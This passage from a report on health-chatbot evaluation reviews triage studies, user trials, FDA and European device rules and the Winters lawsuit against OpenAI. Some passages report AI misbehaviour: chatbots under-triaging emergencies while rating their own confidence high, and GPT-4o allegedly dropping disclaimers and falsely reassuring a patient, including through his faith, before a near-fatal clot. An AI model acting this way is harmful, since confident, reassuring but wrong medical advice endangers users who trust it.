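ChatGPT's 8% is much lower than the 52% from Mount Sinai, but it represents only four of 50 responses. The cases and scoring also differed, although these questions concern the same part of the body as the asthma vignettes. All three models did worse in the high-risk cases, where mistakes can do the most harm.

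In psychiatry, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 vignettes and found 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged an emergency. The chatbots' ratings of their own confidence were high in all 23, so a user can't rely on a chatbot to sound unsure when it is wrong.

The harm from an under-triage error depends on the setting. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested a prototype on 10,030 emergency visits, using a standard hospital scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The prototype gave a less urgent level to 67% of the 1,185 level 1 patients, but it put nearly all of them in level 2 and only 2% any lower. Someone at level 2 is already in hospital and should be seen quickly. By contrast, an error of one level in the Mount Sinai test meant staying at home for up to two more days with a serious asthma attack.

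Trials with real users have also become larger. Between June 2025 and April 2026, researchers offered *SymptomAI* (2026), a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms, to Fitbit users in the United States. Of the 40,000 people who enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation, and the researchers could link 1,228 to a diagnosis that the person later reported. These users described their own symptoms instead of following a script. But the trial randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot, so it can show which version works best but not whether any of them works better than a web search.

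*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) found that people felt better prepared for a doctor's appointment after using a specially designed agent, built on Google's Gemini, than after using an ordinary chatbot. This modest task suits a chatbot well, and feeling prepared has some value in a 15-minute appointment. The trial was similarly limited, though, because it had no group without a chatbot and feeling prepared doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE in a primary care clinic, whereas the AMIE study in *Nature* used simulated patients. A feasibility study mainly establishes whether a larger trial is practical.

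### Whether higher scores carried over into use

None of these studies compared outcomes for people using models with very different HealthBench scores. The Oxford study comes closest, since its three models performed differently when tested without users. In those tests, GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but people who used GPT-4o did about as well as people who used Llama 3.

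In the Kenyan clinics, GPT-4o was useful despite scoring only 32% on HealthBench. OpenAI contrasted rising HealthBench scores with the slow adoption of AI in real care, and argued that the main problem had become putting models to use. The Penda results support this view. GPT-4o helped clinicians when it interrupted them at the right moment with advice about notes they had just written, but not untrained people who had to steer the conversation themselves.

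This result counts against treating a high score as sufficient evidence for a public launch, but it does not show that better models are useless to the public. The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and their users' problems had several causes that newer models may affect differently.

Errors by the model itself are the most likely to have become rarer. The models already named a relevant condition in 95% of scenarios, so they had little room to improve there. But they chose the right action only 56% of the time, and later models seem to be better at this, judging by the asthma vignette with test results.

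Incomplete descriptions of symptoms are partly the model's problem, because a good chatbot can ask for missing details, such as where the pain is. OpenAI's models still had trouble doing this on MentalHealthBench. It is least clear whether users of newer models miss less of the good advice in the replies. One clear recommendation would presumably help more people than a list of possibilities, but a longer and more thorough reply, which scores higher on most rubrics, might make the right answer even harder to find.

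A better model may make less difference in the clinics, because GPT-4o's advice in the trial was already mostly sound and clinicians often didn't follow it. Even a model that made no mistakes could have prevented only some of the treatment failures, which affected about one patient in 50.

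## Who checks the developer's evidence

To sell a home blood-pressure monitor in the United States, a company has to satisfy the FDA, which regulates medical devices, but a company whose chatbot explains the monitor's readings may not have to show the agency anything. Whether it does depends mostly on what the company says the chatbot is for, and much less on how many people use it or how well it does on a benchmark.

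### What a device maker has to show

Under US law, a product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document on products that promote a healthy lifestyle, lists the main duties of device makers. They generally have to register with the agency, notify it before they start selling, label the device properly, follow manufacturing quality rules, and report harm.

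The amount of evidence required depends on the device's risk. Bandages need very little. Makers of many medium-risk devices, including blood-pressure monitors, have to show that the new device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, usually need clinical trials.

Device makers run or pay for most of these tests, as OpenAI does with its benchmarks. But FDA staff examine the results before the device goes on sale, and they can ask for more evidence or refuse to allow the sale. Later, if the maker learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it has to tell the agency.

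### Why a health chatbot may owe none of this

OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore matters legally. Nguyen (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns*, points out that the company might fall under FDA regulation if it had designed the product for those purposes. A stated purpose is one of four ways to avoid a device maker's duties:

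| Way out | What it requires | Would ChatGPT Health qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| No medical purpose | The maker doesn't intend the product for diagnosis, treatment or prevention | OpenAI's wording points this way, but some lawyers disagree |
| General wellness | Only healthy-lifestyle uses, and low risk | Perhaps for advice on sleep or exercise, but probably not for explaining lab results |
| Support for clinicians | Recommendations go to a health professional who can check the reasons for them | No, because its users are patients |
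| No enforcement | The FDA chooses not to apply the rules | In practice, apparently yes |

The wellness guidance covers products for purposes such as fitness, stress and weight management. It excludes those that refer to specific diseases in a diagnostic way, guide treatment or claim clinical accuracy. The FDA wrote these exclusions mainly for wearable sensors and doesn't mention chatbots. Still, a reply that attributes someone's dizziness to orthostatic hypotension and their new medication is hard to describe as lifestyle advice. The agency also warns that a product can fall under this policy even if no one has shown that it is safe or effective.

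The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software for clinicians is exempt. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, which may be why OpenAI forbids those uses in ChatGPT for Healthcare. It must work with ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement, and let them check the basis for its advice. The document also says that software that gives recommendations to patients or carers counts as a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for every such product.

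The FDA says an app that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes is a device, and it intends to oversee such apps. Someone could ask ChatGPT for the same calculation, and a wrong answer would be just as dangerous, but ChatGPT is a general product that its maker doesn't sell for that purpose.

Marty Makary, who led the FDA in January 2026, made clear he didn't plan to pursue services that provide information, like ChatGPT or Google. In MeriTalk's *FDA issues AI guidance for wearables decision support tools*, he says of them that "we're not going to outrun that lion". He didn't want to shut down a product over one inaccurate result, but he wanted to guard against major safety concerns.

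The comparison with Google is partly fair, since nobody expects the FDA to approve individual search results. But a search returns several pages to compare, while ChatGPT Health can give a single answer based on the person's own records. An article in *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that health chatbots are already medical devices under the law and that the FDA should treat them as such. It calls the name "ChatGPT Health" misleading, given that OpenAI says the product isn't for diagnosis.

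A disclaimer doesn't settle a product's purpose, because the FDA can also infer it from the product's design and advertising. HealthBench rewards a model for identifying likely causes and sending people to emergency care, and OpenAI cited it to the public as a reason to trust ChatGPT Health. A lawyer could use this against OpenAI as evidence of a medical purpose. If that discouraged companies from publishing their tests, people would lose useful information about products they would use anyway.

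The rules for clinicians' software have also loosened. The FDA now generally won't enforce device rules against an otherwise qualifying tool that gives a doctor only one recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that many tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. That is a real loss of scrutiny, although a doctor can at least question the tool's advice.

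### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also depends on the purpose that the maker states, including in its advertising. If the maker intends software to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an outside body generally has to check the evidence before the software goes on sale. The checks are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. British rules are based on older EU law and also depend on the intended purpose, but they let the makers of some low-risk software declare for themselves that it complies.

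In these systems, too, a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose can probably avoid the device rules. In January, OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from ChatGPT Health without giving a reason. Device law may have contributed, and so may privacy law, which gives health data special protection in all these places. People there could already ask the ordinary ChatGPT about their health, so the obstacle was more likely the connected records or the medical branding than the answers.

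### Benchmarks in the FDA's new proposals

The FDA may eventually give benchmarks a formal role. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots (FDA, 2026). The agency is considering an evaluation similar to how physicians qualify, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* (2026) explains that the first part would be benchmarking without patients and the second would be clinical confirmation.

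This would treat a score on a benchmark like HealthBench as roughly equivalent to a doctor's written exam, with supervised work still to come. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) describes several forms that supervised work could take, depending on the risk, from clinicians reviewing the answers to silent deployment or a full clinical study.

The level of risk would depend on how much the device does by itself and how much harm an error could cause. A chatbot that explains why blood-pressure tablets can cause dizziness would rank lower than one that changes the prescription. The FDA also wants to assess whole conversations, because a chatbot can start by giving information and end up telling someone what to do.

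One question in the paper is whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a chatbot's output any less directive. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of patients the same advice, adding the disclaimer for only one group, and comparing how many call a doctor. If the same share called in both groups, the disclaimer would benefit the company more than the patients.

Another idea is for the developer of a general model to submit a file about it to the FDA for device makers to use. Filing it wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product was safe and effective. For example, a start-up that built a dizziness app on an OpenAI model couldn't rely on the model's HealthBench score alone.

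The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would suit products that change every few months, but only if the monitoring could detect harm quickly.

None of this is binding yet. The agency received hundreds of comments, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that it still has to develop its policy. Even a strict policy might not affect ChatGPT Health, because the paper is about medical devices and OpenAI doesn't present its product as one.

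### How a drug trial differs

Medical companies normally test their own products. Drug makers pay for most of the large trials that support new drugs, so the fact that OpenAI wrote HealthBench isn't enough reason to distrust it. But drug makers work under rules that limit how much they can influence the results.

| Safeguard | A drug maker's trial | OpenAI's health benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Registration in advance | The company enters the trial in a public register at or near the start | None, so the public usually learns of a test along with its results |
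| Agreed outcome | The plan names the main outcome and how to analyse it | Rubrics fix how to score an answer, but OpenAI has announced no pass mark |
| Outside review | An ethics committee approves the plan, and a regulator examines the data before the drug goes on sale | Nobody has to review the results, but anyone can re-run HealthBench |
| Duty to report harm | The company must report serious unexpected side effects, during the trial and after approval | None under device rules, if the product isn't a device |

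Registering tests in advance matters because a company that runs ten tests and publishes the best three can mislead people even if every number is accurate. OpenAI cited different evidence at almost every health launch, and outsiders can't tell whether it left out worse results. It did publish the falling scores of its Instant models, which is a point in its favour. To remove the doubt, the company could post a short notice before each test, listing the model, settings, grader and pass mark.

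The notice should also state how many cases the test needs. McKinney and colleagues recommend calculating this in advance, so that a study can detect a difference that matters to patients. Suppose one model gives dangerous replies in 1% of emergencies and another in 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 2,300 independent conversations for each model. HealthBench has only 482 in its emergency theme, so it could easily miss such a difference.

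They also recommend testing a fixed version of a model. A drug company sells the same pill it tested, but OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant within weeks of publishing its health scores. Requiring a full trial for every update would be excessive, since it might keep people on a worse model for months. Re-running a benchmark and publishing the new score is much cheaper than a trial.

The duty to report harm would be the hardest to copy. When someone has a bad reaction to a drug, the doctor usually knows what they took. If someone stays at home on a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital, the doctor may never learn about the advice, and OpenAI may never find out that the person was admitted. A reporting system would have to let patients and doctors submit cases along with the conversation, and someone would have to judge whether the advice had contributed to the harm.

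A university can repeat HealthBench for a small fraction of what most drug trials cost, and without putting patients at risk. But even with every safeguard in the table, HealthBench would measure the quality of replies, while a drug trial measures what happens to patients.

### MedHELM, Medmarks and other outside tests

Researchers outside the AI companies also build tests. The Stanford-led MedHELM is based on a list of 121 clinical tasks that clinicians checked, according to McKinney and colleagues. Medmarks, an open-source suite, tests many models on a collection of medical benchmarks.

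These suites reduce any one developer's influence, because OpenAI doesn't choose the tasks or decide how much each one counts. They also cover enough kinds of medical work to show which ones a model does well and which it does badly. A hospital that wants help with notes can look at the results for notes, which are more relevant to it than an overall score.

However, the average can hide these differences. McKinney and colleagues also caution that the separate tasks may not resemble a complete clinical workflow. A model could summarise a dizzy patient's notes well and write the patient a clear message, but fail to notice that the message contradicts the notes. A suite that reuses existing tests has their faults too, such as exam questions that nearly every new model answers correctly.

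These suites are also limited because they mostly test models through developer interfaces, whereas ChatGPT users get a product with its own instructions, web search and memory of earlier conversations. To test ChatGPT Health, the Mount Sinai researchers had to enter their cases through its website after the launch. Outsiders can do this without OpenAI's permission, but they can't see how the product performs in real conversations or delay a release.

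### The lawsuit by Scott Winters

A court might have that power. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over advice he got from GPT-4o. His lawsuit came up at OpenAI's July press briefing. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), dated 21 July, he had been ill since 2022 and several doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024.

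According to the complaint, GPT-4o's answers were fairly careful at first. In October 2024 it answered a user's question about a numb thigh by listing possible causes and recommending that he consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting a prostate test without that recommendation and offering to help with a treatment plan. The complaint alleges that disclaimers became rarer as his conversations got longer.

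GPT-4o later told Winters that his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure were not yet serious, and encouraged him to stay in his recliner and move as little as possible. About two weeks later, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and GPT-4o described it as "not something dangerous". Hours after that, on 13 July 2025, blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. His doctors said immobility had probably caused them.

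These are one side's allegations, based on a selection from hundreds of messages. If they are accurate, HealthBench would probably miss this kind of failure because it scores single replies. Winters says the bad advice built up over months, in a product that remembered his earlier chats and used his religious faith to reassure him.

Winters wants damages and a court order that pauses OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. ChatGPT Health came out six months after his emergency and ran on a different model from the one he used, so he would have to persuade the court that the newer product has similar faults. The complaint's request for an audit doesn't define "safe", so the auditors, like OpenAI, would have to decide what result is good enough.

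Some of his other requests could do harm. He wants ChatGPT to refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, which would rule out good answers as well as bad ones. He also wants it to end a conversation automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. A person with chest pain should stop chatting and call an ambulance, but may still need to know what to do while waiting for it.

OpenAI replied that it is misguided to blame chatbots alone when something goes wrong with a person's care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice*. Ashley Alexander gave much the same reply at the briefing. The point is reasonable in the case of Winters, who had other sources of advice, including relatives who urged him to see a doctor. It is less relevant to the request for an audit, which could be justified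 even if ChatGPT were only partly to blame.

The court has grouped the case with other lawsuits about ChatGPT, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's summary from shortly after the filing. One of them concerns Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose. His family sued in May, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports, and also wants the court to pause ChatGPT Health. OpenAI still opened its health features to all US adults on 23 July, two days after the date on Winters' complaint.

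ArentFox Schiff advises AI developers to commission independent audits of health tools for consumers and to record the dates of their safety tests, because plaintiffs will probably demand those records. A court could then examine evidence that no regulator asked to see before the launch. But such a lawsuit starts only after someone has been hurt, and if the parties settle, the records may stay private.
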